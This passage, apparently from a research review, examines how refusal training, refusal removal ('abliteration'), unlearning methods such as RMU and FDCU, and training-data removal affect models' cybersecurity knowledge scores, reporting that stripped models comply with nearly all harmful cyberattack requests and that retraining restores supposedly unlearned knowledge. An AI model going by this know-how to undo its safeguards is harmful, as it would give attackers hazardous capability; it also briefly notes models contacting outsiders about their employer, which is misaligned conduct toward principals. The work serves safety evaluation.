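The team also removed the refusal direction from Llama's activations while it answered multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the answer letters hardly changed, which suggests that the direction carries little of the information the model uses to choose an answer.

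### Disabling the components that choose the letter

These measurements show that refusal is absent when the model picks a letter, but not that picking a letter causes the absence. To test that, the team disabled some of the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) had found that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contribute noticeably to the answer letters. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, in which a model settles on the content of an answer and then links it to a letter.

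Epifantsev and colleagues ranked Llama's attention heads by how much they promoted the four answer letters, then disabled the top ten. They tested the effect on held-out questions that Llama usually refused without options but answered correctly with them. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers changed very little.

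So the heads that produce the letter help to keep refusal down, but even without them Llama was far more likely to give the correct letter than to refuse. Some of the rise may also occur because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so making the letters less likely makes other tokens, including "I", more likely. Disabling the random heads can't rule this out, because it didn't make the letters less likely.

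The evidence from Qwen is much weaker, so the causal claim depends on the Llama results alone. Qwen's similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero with and without options, and the team calls this result suggestive rather than confirmatory. When they disabled the corresponding heads, the probability of the correct letter fell much less than in Llama, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero.

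### The instruction to give only a letter

The two versions of each question differed in their instructions as well as their options. The multiple-choice prompt told the model to reply with only a letter, while the open-ended prompt asked for an accurate answer. To find out which change mattered, the team took 154 questions that Llama usually refused without options but answered correctly with them. They then varied the instructions while keeping the options.

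When the prompt included the options but no instruction to answer with only a letter, the refusal token still had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice had much less effect. The result was similar for three wordings of the instruction, wherever it appeared in the prompt. Qwen also committed to a letter only when given the instruction, though the team could test this on just 40 correctly answered questions.

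The instruction to answer with only a letter prevents the refusal more than the presence of options does. The timing inside Llama also fits this explanation. Llama's similarity to the refusal direction is already low at layer 11, before the letter forms at layers 15 to 18, so the choice of letter can't be the cause. The model has probably responded to the instruction by layer 11.

Testers therefore need to report the exact prompt. If one team asks only for a letter and another lets the model explain its answer first, the second team may record refusals that the first never sees.

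### What a correct letter shows

If refusal training had erased the knowledge it targets, a model should do worse on the questions it refuses most. Llama didn't, which is evidence that it was withholding the knowledge and that training hadn't erased much of it. This isn't conclusive, because the often-refused questions might have been easier to begin with. The study also didn't test either model as it was before safety tuning, so it can't show whether tuning lowered overall scores.

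A multiple-choice score can show that a model has knowledge it refuses to state, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model would refuse an open-ended question. Llama refused open-ended questions almost eight times as often as Qwen, yet both models almost always gave a letter when the prompt required one.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Picking the right option is easier than writing the answer without help, so a model that picks correctly but refuses the open-ended version might have been unable to answer it anyway. Epifantsev and colleagues describe Llama as having hazardous knowledge that it declines to state, but they didn't grade the open-ended replies, so they can't tell how much of that knowledge the model could have stated.

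In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between recognition and recall with ordinary words. They gave models a definition and asked for the word, up to 21 times. One definition described countries that manage their international relations independently, without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. It chose the correct word, "unilateralism", when given four options in any order. It also produced the correct word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u".

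Llama-3.1-8B never produced the right word for 23.3% of the 1,503 English definitions, or about 350 words, but it reliably recognised 292 of them. Across the models, giving the first letter raised success on English words they had failed to produce by about 50 percentage points compared with trying again. The models had therefore stored many of the words in some form, even though they couldn't produce them from the definition alone.

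The gap was smaller in a comparison of larger models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 50 MMLU questions in both forms. They got 85.4% right with options and 76.2% without. Part of that difference comes from questions that didn't make complete sense without their options, and the two forms had different scorers.

Suryanto and colleagues wrote 240 open-ended security questions to go with their multiple-choice test. Apart from Qwen3-8B and the team's own models, the small instruction-tuned models got 40 to 51% of the open-ended questions right, compared with 71 to 80% of the multiple-choice ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the answer options alone. But it suggests that a small model's high multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well it can explain security in its own words.

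Clues in the options, like those in some CTIBench questions, affect WMDP too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all chose the correct answer to 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question. If they had guessed independently, this would have happened about 20 times. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a cybersecurity example, from a very small sample, of a question that a model could answer from the name of a setting. The correct answer is that "max_len" in a fuzzing tool sets the maximum length of a test input.

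Xia and colleagues tested how much of their results such inference could explain. They replaced the correct word with a wrong one that seemed to fit the definition, and models chose this decoy in 27.6 to 41.2% of cases. When the correct word was restored, models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Inference from the options therefore accounts for some correct choices, but probably not most.

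In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) told models to give wrong answers to questions they knew, then used their activations to work out which option they recognised as correct. Across eight models, this method identified the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models didn't know. The questions came from several tests, including WMDP's cybersecurity set. The results show that a model can hold the right answer internally while giving a different one, though giving a false answer on request isn't the same as refusing.

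Epifantsev and colleagues could test recall with replies they already have. For every question that Llama refused one to five times out of ten, it also wrote at least five replies that the program didn't count as refusals. Grading those replies would show whether Llama can produce the answer when it doesn't refuse, and therefore how much of its apparent knowledge is more than recognition. It wouldn't show this for questions that Llama refuses every time.

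### Counting refusals by their wording

Searching replies for set phrases is a crude way to detect refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared this method and a trained classifier with human labels of replies to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 90.0% of the time, and the classifier agreed 96.3% of the time. In Gringras' study, counting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

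An error rate of 10% would be serious if the errors were random, since Llama's overall refusal rate was only 10.1%. But random errors would rarely make a question count as often refused, because that required at least six of its ten replies to match. A repeated error could, for instance if "I cannot" kept appearing in useful answers.

The program could also have missed refusals. Of the Llama replies that it didn't count as refusals, 1.7%, or about 560, began with "I". If all of these were refusals, the rate would rise only from 10.1% to 11.6%. The program would still miss a refusal that began differently, or a vague reply that avoided the question. Such misses would mean that the true gap between the two forms is larger than the measured one, so they wouldn't weaken the main finding.

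### Two small models

Both models have 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same layers or heads matter in larger ones. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured only one refusal direction, which may not capture every kind of refusal, even within one model. Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs almost unrelated. Low similarity to one direction therefore doesn't mean that every sign of refusal had disappeared.

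The behavioural result seems more likely to carry over, since *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) also found that several models refused more when the prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. The size of the effect in a current model is harder to guess, especially if safe-completion training, like that used for GPT-5, has replaced many of its outright refusals with limited answers.

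## Knowledge scores after refusals are removed

Weakening a finished model's tendency to refuse requests, by editing its weights directly or training it further, hardly changes its score on WMDP-Cyber, a test of attack-related knowledge. In nine pairs of open-weight models, the original and the altered version scored within about one percentage point of each other, although the altered versions complied with far more harmful requests.

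### General knowledge

The broadest result comes from a July 2026 experiment on 24 open models, which found no large loss of general knowledge after refusals were removed. Accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell by 2.8 percentage points in one model and changed by no more than 0.6 points in the other 23.

A loss of security knowledge might not have been. The experimenters used 25 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so only 25 of the 1,425 questions were about computer security. Suppose a model knew 80% of those answers and the alteration wiped out half of that knowledge. Allowing for lucky guesses, it would lose

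$$25 \times 0.40 \times 0.75 = 7.5$$

correct answers, or about 0.5 points of its total score. That is within the range of changes in the 23 models. MMLU's security questions also don't test hazardous facts. And in a few of the models, refusals barely fell, so their steady scores say little about what happens when refusals disappear.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares six models on 1,000 MMLU questions in three conditions: unaltered, with refusals removed, and, as a control, with a random alteration of the same kind. Removing refusals changed five of the six scores by 0.7 points or less, and four of those five went up slightly. The random alteration never changed a score by more than 0.6 points.

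The exception was Qwen3-32B, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% after its refusals were removed but scored 74.8% after the random alteration. The lower score may reflect real damage, but it could also be chance, since the difference is 21 questions and the totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction.

### Security knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide the most direct evidence on security. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama and Qwen models on WMDP-Cyber before and after removing their refusals. They also gave each version 516 open-ended requests about cyberattacks and had another model judge whether it complied. The table shows the nine pairs in which they altered the weights directly, in per cent:

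| Model | WMDP-Cyber, original | WMDP-Cyber, refusals removed | Complied, original | Complied, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36 | 36 | 3 | 71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | 40 | 3 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 46 | 1 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 55 | 19 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57 | 58 | 12 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41 | 41 | 58 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 53 | 21 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 62 | 21 | 100 |
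| Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 64 | 21 | 99 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing almost every request to refusing almost none, and its knowledge score stayed the same.

A single WMDP-Cyber score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.2 points, and the published scores are rounded to the nearest point, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. But if a model scoring 55% had lost half of what it knew, its score would be expected to drop about 15 points, which would have been noticeable.

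The similar scores are less surprising because Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a refusal couldn't lower the original model's score. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused WMDP questions when it had to reply with a letter, so even a method that could record refusals might have recorded few.

There appears to be no published comparison of this kind on CyberMetric, SecEval or CTIBench, so the most direct test of whether the broad, mostly defensive knowledge they cover survives safety tuning is missing. WMDP-Cyber is probably a better test for hidden knowledge, but a comparison on CyberMetric using written answers would show whether refusals lower the original model's score in ordinary use.

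The team also made 33 copies through further training, whose scores on WMDP-Cyber were less consistent. Most stayed within 3 points of the original model's score, but one copy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 61% to 53% and one of Qwen2.5-72B from 63% to 54%.

Some of the damage didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores. Dombrowski and colleagues had the models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, and another model rated the replies. One further-trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2 points on WMDP-Cyber, but its trivia rating fell from 93% to 70%. The copy with directly altered weights had almost the same security score but a trivia rating of 92%.

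### Longer reasoning

Knowledge tests mostly measure recall of single facts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports larger losses on tasks that take many steps. It covers four models that reason at length before they answer, tested on contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. In all but two comparisons, the version without refusals scored lower, typically by 5 to 30% of the original score. A model that started at 60% would score between 42% and 57%.

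Small errors can accumulate over a long solution, which might explain the difference. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the alteration lowers this to 98%. The change would be hard to notice on a one-step question, but on a 30-step problem the chance of getting every step right would fall from $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ to $0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$, a relative loss of about a quarter. The study suggests another explanation, that the activity behind refusal partly overlaps with the activity behind general ability. Both could be true.

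Such losses don't seem inevitable. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss extensively to refuse harmful prompts, then made its own reduced-refusal version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that such a version can keep its capabilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while refusing almost no unsafe prompts.

### Confidence and judgement

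A model can become a worse adviser even if its score stays the same. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 90% before an alteration, but gives B 45% and A 30% afterwards. It still picks B, so its score doesn't change, but its confidence in B has halved. If this happens on many questions, it changes the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

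Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such side effects in a task unrelated to refusal. ("Abliteration" is a common name for one way of removing refusals.) The study compared two original models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions whose refusals had been removed. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and used the same briefings to bet on whether share prices would rise or fall. It bet five times on each of 60 Polish companies in each of 18 weeks, making 5,400 decisions in total. The original models never refused, so removing refusals couldn't have revealed opinions that refusals had hidden.

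| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | Up 12.2 points | Up 7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | From 3.68 to 2.73 | From 3.46 to 1.29 |

Both altered models became more optimistic, in weeks when the market fell as well as in weeks when it rose. Qwen's stated confidence increased, while Gemma's decreased very slightly. None of the models predicted prices better than a coin toss, so Qwen became less well calibrated because its confidence rose without its accuracy improving.

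If the same thing happened on security questions, an analyst who double-checks only the answers a model seems unsure about would check fewer answers and miss more mistakes. Nobody has shown that it does. Fafuła tested one role, in Polish, and the same publisher had altered both models. The study also lacks a randomly altered model for comparison, so any change of similar size to the weights might cause the same shifts.

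A pilot study wrongly suggested that removing a model's refusals makes it express low confidence less often. Fafuła had compared an original and an altered copy that were compressed to low precision with different software. With uncompressed copies, the altered Gemma expressed low confidence more often than the original.

The altered Gemma also came with an outdated chat template, which wrapped its instructions in stray brackets and formatting codes. Fafuła discarded that model's entire run and repeated it with the original model's template.

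Removing refusals can have an even larger effect on decisions that have no answer key. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) measures what models do when they find documents that suggest wrongdoing in the organisation while working on an assigned task. With refusals removed, the share of cases in which the model contacted outsiders fell from 43.4% to 6.9% for Gemma-12B and from 27.5% to 0.3% for Mistral-24B. It changed by only one or two points for Llama-8B and a Qwen programming model. The benchmark's overall measure of misaligned behaviour fell for Gemma and Mistral but rose for the other two.

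The lower rates aren't clearly better or worse, because it's debatable whether a model should report its employer. But they show that removing refusals can change how a model acts on information, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

### What follows from level scores

With its refusals removed, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46% on WMDP-Cyber, which means it knew about 28% of the answers after subtracting lucky guesses. If removing refusals adds no knowledge, the original model knew at least that much, even though it complied with only 1% of the open-ended requests. The original also scored 46%, so removing refusals doesn't seem to have destroyed much knowledge either.

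Dombrowski and colleagues go further and conclude that the safety measures mainly reduce compliance without affecting dangerous capabilities. Comparing each model's scores with and without refusals can't establish this alone. If safety training had erased some facts, they would be missing from both versions, and the scores would still be level. Detecting that loss requires a comparison with the model before safety training.

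For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest available evidence comes from Suryanto and colleagues, who found that the tuned version scored 1.9 points lower than the base version on questions about offensive security. A drop this small makes it unlikely that tuning removed much of the model's knowledge of attacks, though it may have removed some.

The inference also depends on the method used to alter the model. Changing the weights directly, without training on new text, gives a model no obvious way to learn which port a service uses or how a particular exploit works. Training on security material can teach it such facts, so the inference wouldn't hold for models like those of ElZemity and colleagues.

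It is often unclear what else has changed in copies published by third parties. Zabihi and Pelaseyed point out that the word "abliterated" in a model's name is only the publisher's description. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) calls such copies useful for paired comparisons but "not perfect counterfactuals". This is less of a worry for the nine WMDP-Cyber pairs, because the team itself altered the models and tested both versions in the same way.

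Total scores could also stay level because gains on some items cancel out losses on others. This seems unlikely, since the gains and losses would have to nearly match in all nine pairs, in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Item-by-item results would show whether it happened.

It is harder to say how much of this knowledge a user could get out of the altered model. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its WMDP score by the share of harmful requests it complies with. For Llama-3.1-8B and cyberattacks, the estimate rises from

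$$0.46 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.46 \times 0.98 \approx 0.45.$$

Almost all of the increase comes from compliance. A model that knew nothing, never refused and guessed every answer would still score 0.25, so the second figure makes the model look more capable than it is. The team also concedes that the estimate will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in WMDP. Their judge checked whether the replies to the 516 requests complied, but had no answer key to check whether they were correct.

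## What scores look like when knowledge itself is removed

The steady scores of models whose refusals were removed would mean little if WMDP-Cyber couldn't detect a loss of knowledge. Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge, provides a check. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the test in 2024 along with an unlearning method that cut three models' WMDP-Cyber scores from 44–52% to 28–31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The test can therefore detect a large loss, though it's harder to say whether the models lost the knowledge or only the ability to use it.

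### How RMU works

The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), needs a collection of hazardous text and a collection of ordinary text. For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub for passages on hacking and used a language model to keep only those with detailed content on attacks. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The team didn't train on the WMDP questions themselves, so the models can't simply have learned to get those questions wrong.

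RMU trains a copy of the model on both collections and compares its activations with those of the original. Let $h(t)$ be the original model's activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h'(t)$ the copy's activations at the same layer. Training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{hazardous } t} \lVert h'(t) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget loss}} + \alpha\, \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{ordinary } t} \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain loss}}.$$

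Here $u$ is a fixed random unit vector, $c$ sets the size of the target, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss.

The forget loss pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless target. Suppose each token had only two activations and the target $c\,u$ was (3, 4). A token with activations (1, 0) would have a forget loss of $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$, whatever the text was about. As the loss falls, the activations for a passage on finding software flaws and a passage on tapping network traffic become more similar, so later layers have less information to distinguish the two. The retain loss penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text.

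An earlier version of RMU tried to push the activations towards those of a novice. The team then found that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked by making the activations on hazardous text too large for later layers to process, not by finding and deleting individual facts. RMU changes the weights in only three neighbouring layers and leaves most of the model as it was.

### Scores before and after

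The team tested RMU on three instruction-tuned open-weight models. The table shows their scores before and after, in per cent:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
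| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Corrected for lucky guesses, Yi's WMDP-Cyber score fell from about 33% to about 5%. Zephyr's corrected score fell by a similar proportion, and Mixtral's by slightly less. The remaining uncorrected scores exceed the 25% expected from guessing by slightly more than the margin of error, which is about ±2 points. But some WMDP questions contain clues to the right option, so a model with no relevant knowledge might also score slightly above 25%.

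The team scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so refusals can't explain the drop. The models also still handled multiple-choice questions properly. The team applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, and chemistry scores fell by at most 3.2 points.

A low WMDP-Cyber score can also come from general damage to the model, which a tester who looked at that score alone could mistake for successful unlearning. Of three older unlearning methods the team tried on Zephyr, one lowered its WMDP-Cyber score to 35.0% but also lowered its MMLU score from 58.1% to 40.7%. Another left the WMDP-Cyber score almost unchanged at 39.5% but reduced Zephyr's rating on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.00. With RMU, that rating fell only to 7.10.

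### Damage to harmless security knowledge

RMU removed much more knowledge than intended. On the computer-security part of MMLU, Zephyr got 20 fewer questions right out of 100, Mixtral 22 fewer and Yi 38 fewer. The overall MMLU scores barely show this loss, and even Yi's fell by only 2 points.

Li, Pan and colleagues give "Ransomware is a type of malware" as an example of the general knowledge that unlearning should leave in place. They attribute the damage to the ordinary text they used, Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, which gave the model little indication of which security facts to keep. They had also collected texts on operating systems, databases and programming for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was clearly different from the hazardous text. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

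Lifting refusals for trusted defenders wouldn't restore knowledge that unlearning has removed. The team suggests giving ordinary users the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as security professionals, the original.

MMLU's computer-security questions test textbook knowledge, as CyberMetric's do, and scores on them fell sharply even though the team had targeted offensive material. If ordinary safety tuning erased knowledge of attacks and damaged related knowledge in the same way, CyberMetric scores would probably fall too. But the tuned version of Llama 3.1-8B scored at most 1.4 points below the base version on the 500-question CyberMetric test. Tuning could still have erased a few hazardous facts without affecting related knowledge.

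### Removed or suppressed

The team checked whether the unlearned models still held the answers internally. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe is a simple program that predicts the right option from a model's activations. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing. When the team tried to force Yi to answer open-ended questions, it produced gibberish, but they tried only one question each for biology and cybersecurity.

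These checks make it unlikely that the models were merely declining to answer, but they don't prove that the knowledge was gone, because a linear probe can detect only information stored in a fairly simple form. The researchers concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since it alters only three layers. When they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr, and then trained it further on the hazardous security text, its WMDP-Cyber performance recovered. They conclude that RMU doesn't reduce the risk from open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

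*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, a September 2026 paper, offers an explanation of how unlearning can produce a low score without removing much knowledge. Training tends to meet its objective in the easiest way. It may change parameters that previously played little part so that they suppress a hazardous answer, rather than weaken the parameters that promote it.

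An invented example with numbers may help. Before a model assigns probabilities to the four letters, it gives each letter a raw score. Suppose its stored knowledge adds 4 to the raw score of the right letter and the other three letters stay at 0. The right letter then gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} \approx 95\%.$$

Suppose a model's knowledge of a fact gives the right letter on a four-choice question a raw score of 4, while the other three letters score 0. Unlearning can reduce the 4 to 0, which lowers the right letter's probability to 25%. It can also leave the 4 in place and train other parameters to subtract 4, which gives the same probability. Both models would get the same result on the knowledge test. But if later training weakens the second model's suppression from −4 to −1, the right letter's raw score rises to 3 and its probability to about 87%, even if the training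 text never mentioned the fact.

A model suppressed this way still picks a letter when asked, rather than refusing, but its choice is no better than a guess. Its score also differs from that of a model deliberately avoiding the right answer. If Yi had avoided every answer it knew and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 17%, well below chance, and a tester would have noticed. None of the unlearned models scored below 25%.

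### Constrained erasure and retraining

The September paper's own method, FDCU, tries to prevent suppression by limiting which parameters unlearning may change. It first estimates how much each parameter $\theta_i$ contributes to a hazardous output $y$ after a prompt $x$:

$$A_i = \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

A positive value means the parameter promotes the output. Zero or a negative value means it does nothing or already works against it. FDCU then scales down each change $g_i$ that ordinary unlearning would make:

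$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{1}{1 + a f_i} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + b m_i} \cdot g_i.$$

The first factor protects parameters that matter for ordinary text, and $f_i$ measures how much each one matters. In the second factor, $m_i$ is 1 for parameters that didn't promote the hazardous output and 0 for those that did. The researchers settled on $b = 20$, so a parameter that didn't promote the output can change by only 1/21, or about 5%, as much as it would under ordinary unlearning. Most of the change has to come from parameters that did promote it.

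The researchers compared FDCU with four other methods on three models. They measured WMDP-Cyber after unlearning and again after further training on a sample of the material the models were supposed to forget. The first number in each cell is the score after unlearning and the second is the score after retraining, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
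| Gradient ascent | 37.4 → 45.1 | 35.4 → 59.6 | 38.7 → 50.1 |
| ELM | 30.1 → 35.7 | 27.2 → 38.5 | 28.1 → 39.4 |
| SSIUU | 32.3 → 33.4 | 33.2 → 35.6 | 30.2 → 32.4 |
| CIR | 31.3 → 31.5 | 27.9 → 27.1 | 27.5 → 27.9 |
| FDCU | 29.8 → 31.0 | 27.3 → 27.4 | 27.2 → 27.2 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the hazardous text less probable. ELM trains the model towards text that the model itself rates as less typical of the dangerous subject. SSIUU penalises growth in suppressing parameters, and CIR is designed to avoid disturbing activity that hazardous and ordinary text have in common.

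The Llama results for ELM and FDCU show why it matters to test again after retraining. Straight after unlearning, the ELM version scored 27.2% and the FDCU version 27.3%. After retraining, they scored 38.5% and 27.4%.

The table has no scores from before unlearning, so it is uncertain how far they fell. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B scored 46%, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters scored 41% and 53%. The Llama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen in the table therefore probably started in the forties. If so, the best methods brought both models most of the way down to chance level, and gradient ascent followed by retraining returned them to about their starting scores or higher.

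Llama's 59.6% after retraining is well above what earlier tests suggest the original model would score. The two studies may have scored the questions differently, but the retraining may also have taught the model something new, in which case the score overstates how much knowledge was recovered.

Comparing the methods helps somewhat. Retraining raised Llama's score by 24.2 points after gradient ascent but lowered it by 0.8 after CIR. If the retraining had simply taught every model the same facts, the scores in each column should have risen by similar amounts. The difference suggests that gradient ascent had left much more of the knowledge in place, but some methods may instead make it harder for a model to learn about the subject at all. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge and see how far its score rises.

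FDCU's advantage over CIR is small. Their WMDP-Cyber scores in the table never differ by more than 1.5 points, and CIR is slightly better on Llama after retraining. This is expected because FDCU used CIR's forget loss in these tests. The researchers also tested FDCU without the limit on suppressing parameters, but only in an experiment on refusing harmful requests, where the refusal rate after retraining was 81.2% without the limit and 88.6% with it. This result supports their explanation more directly for refusals than for security knowledge.

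The paper describes the loss of general ability as nearly zero. This is fair for the two Qwen models, whose MMLU scores fell by 0.4 and 0.5 points, but Llama's score fell from 66.6% to 62.8%. The paper gives no separate score for computer security, where RMU did the most damage, so it's unclear whether newer methods have solved that problem.

Other researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed, and a method that withstands one kind of retraining may not withstand another.

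### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also leave the material out of training, so that it doesn't have to be removed later. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this to some extent with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model tries things out and is rewarded for success. Moonshot kept general coding skills, and said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

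Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

This test requires the model to exploit real software flaws. There are no answer options, so a model that guesses should score close to zero. It isn't a knowledge test, because success depends on writing code, using tools and correcting mistakes as well as knowing facts about vulnerabilities.

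The fairest comparison is between the uncut and released versions of K3.1 Pro, which differ in the removed data. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% in the uncut version to 19% in the released one. The released version still kept about 83% of the uncut version's gain over K3. Much of that gain probably came from better general coding, which Moonshot chose to keep. Someone who can debug a large program already has many of the skills needed to find out why it crashes and how the crash could be exploited.

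The data removal also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also concludes that the two share a base. The cuts therefore probably affected the added training, not the text K3 was first trained on. K3 was already capable at cyber tasks. NIST found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for such tasks as of June 2026. If K3's original training text covered a type of flaw, leaving similar texts out of later training wouldn't remove that knowledge.

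The drop from 90.5% to 81% could mean that the released model knows fewer facts, or that it knows the same facts but has had less practice using them. WMDP-Cyber scores for both versions would help distinguish these explanations, because practice in carrying out attacks should matter less on a multiple-choice test.

The released model remains very capable, whatever it lost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests on three simulated networks, the model did about as well as one of Anthropic's leading models from June 2026.

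### Refusal training, unlearning and data removal compared

| Approach | Scores | What later changes do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Little sign of a loss on WMDP-Cyber | Editing the weights to remove refusals leaves the score within about a point |
| Unlearning with RMU | WMDP-Cyber falls by 16 to 21 points | Further training restores performance |
| Unlearning with CIR or FDCU | WMDP-Cyber at 27 to 31% | Retraining adds at most 1.2 points |
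| Data removal, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81% instead of 90.5% on a practical test | Not known |

Refusal training and unlearning affect test scores very differently. Llama-3.1-8B refused almost every open-ended request about cyberattacks but still scored 46% on WMDP-Cyber. If refusal training worked like unlearning, the score should have been far lower.

The unlearning results also make it less plausible that refusal training accidentally erases security knowledge. Researchers who tried to remove this knowledge deliberately, using methods such as gradient ascent on hazardous text, have often only suppressed it. Refusal training isn't designed to remove knowledge, so it would be a little strange if it regularly did so.

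That argument applies to large losses. WMDP-Cyber, with its margin of error of about ±2.2 points, could easily miss a small one. If safety tuning had erased a tenth of the 28% of answers that Llama-3.1-8B knew, the expected drop would be

$$0.28 \times 0.10 \times 0.75 \approx 2.1\%,$$

or about 2 percentage points, which is no larger than the margin.

Data removal is harder to compare with the other two because Moonshot tested its model's practical skill, while the unlearning researchers tested their models' recall. A model can lose practical skill while its knowledge score stays level. It could also lose some facts and make up for them on a practical task by reading the program's code or searching for documentation. The 9.5-point drop on Moonshot's test therefore can't be converted into a drop on WMDP-Cyber, and it doesn't show that leaving data out removes less knowledge than unlearning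 does.

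## Security tasks done by models with and without refusals

Removing a model's refusals hardly changes its score on knowledge tests, but it can change how well the model does practical security work. In three studies from 2026, models with their refusals removed did better than the originals on some tasks and worse on others, and refusals often don't explain the difference.

### Knowledge and hacking challenges

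A model can gain security knowledge without getting better at using it. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model at the time, with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Both models answered public sets of security questions and attempted 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier did clearly better on the questions but no better on the challenges.

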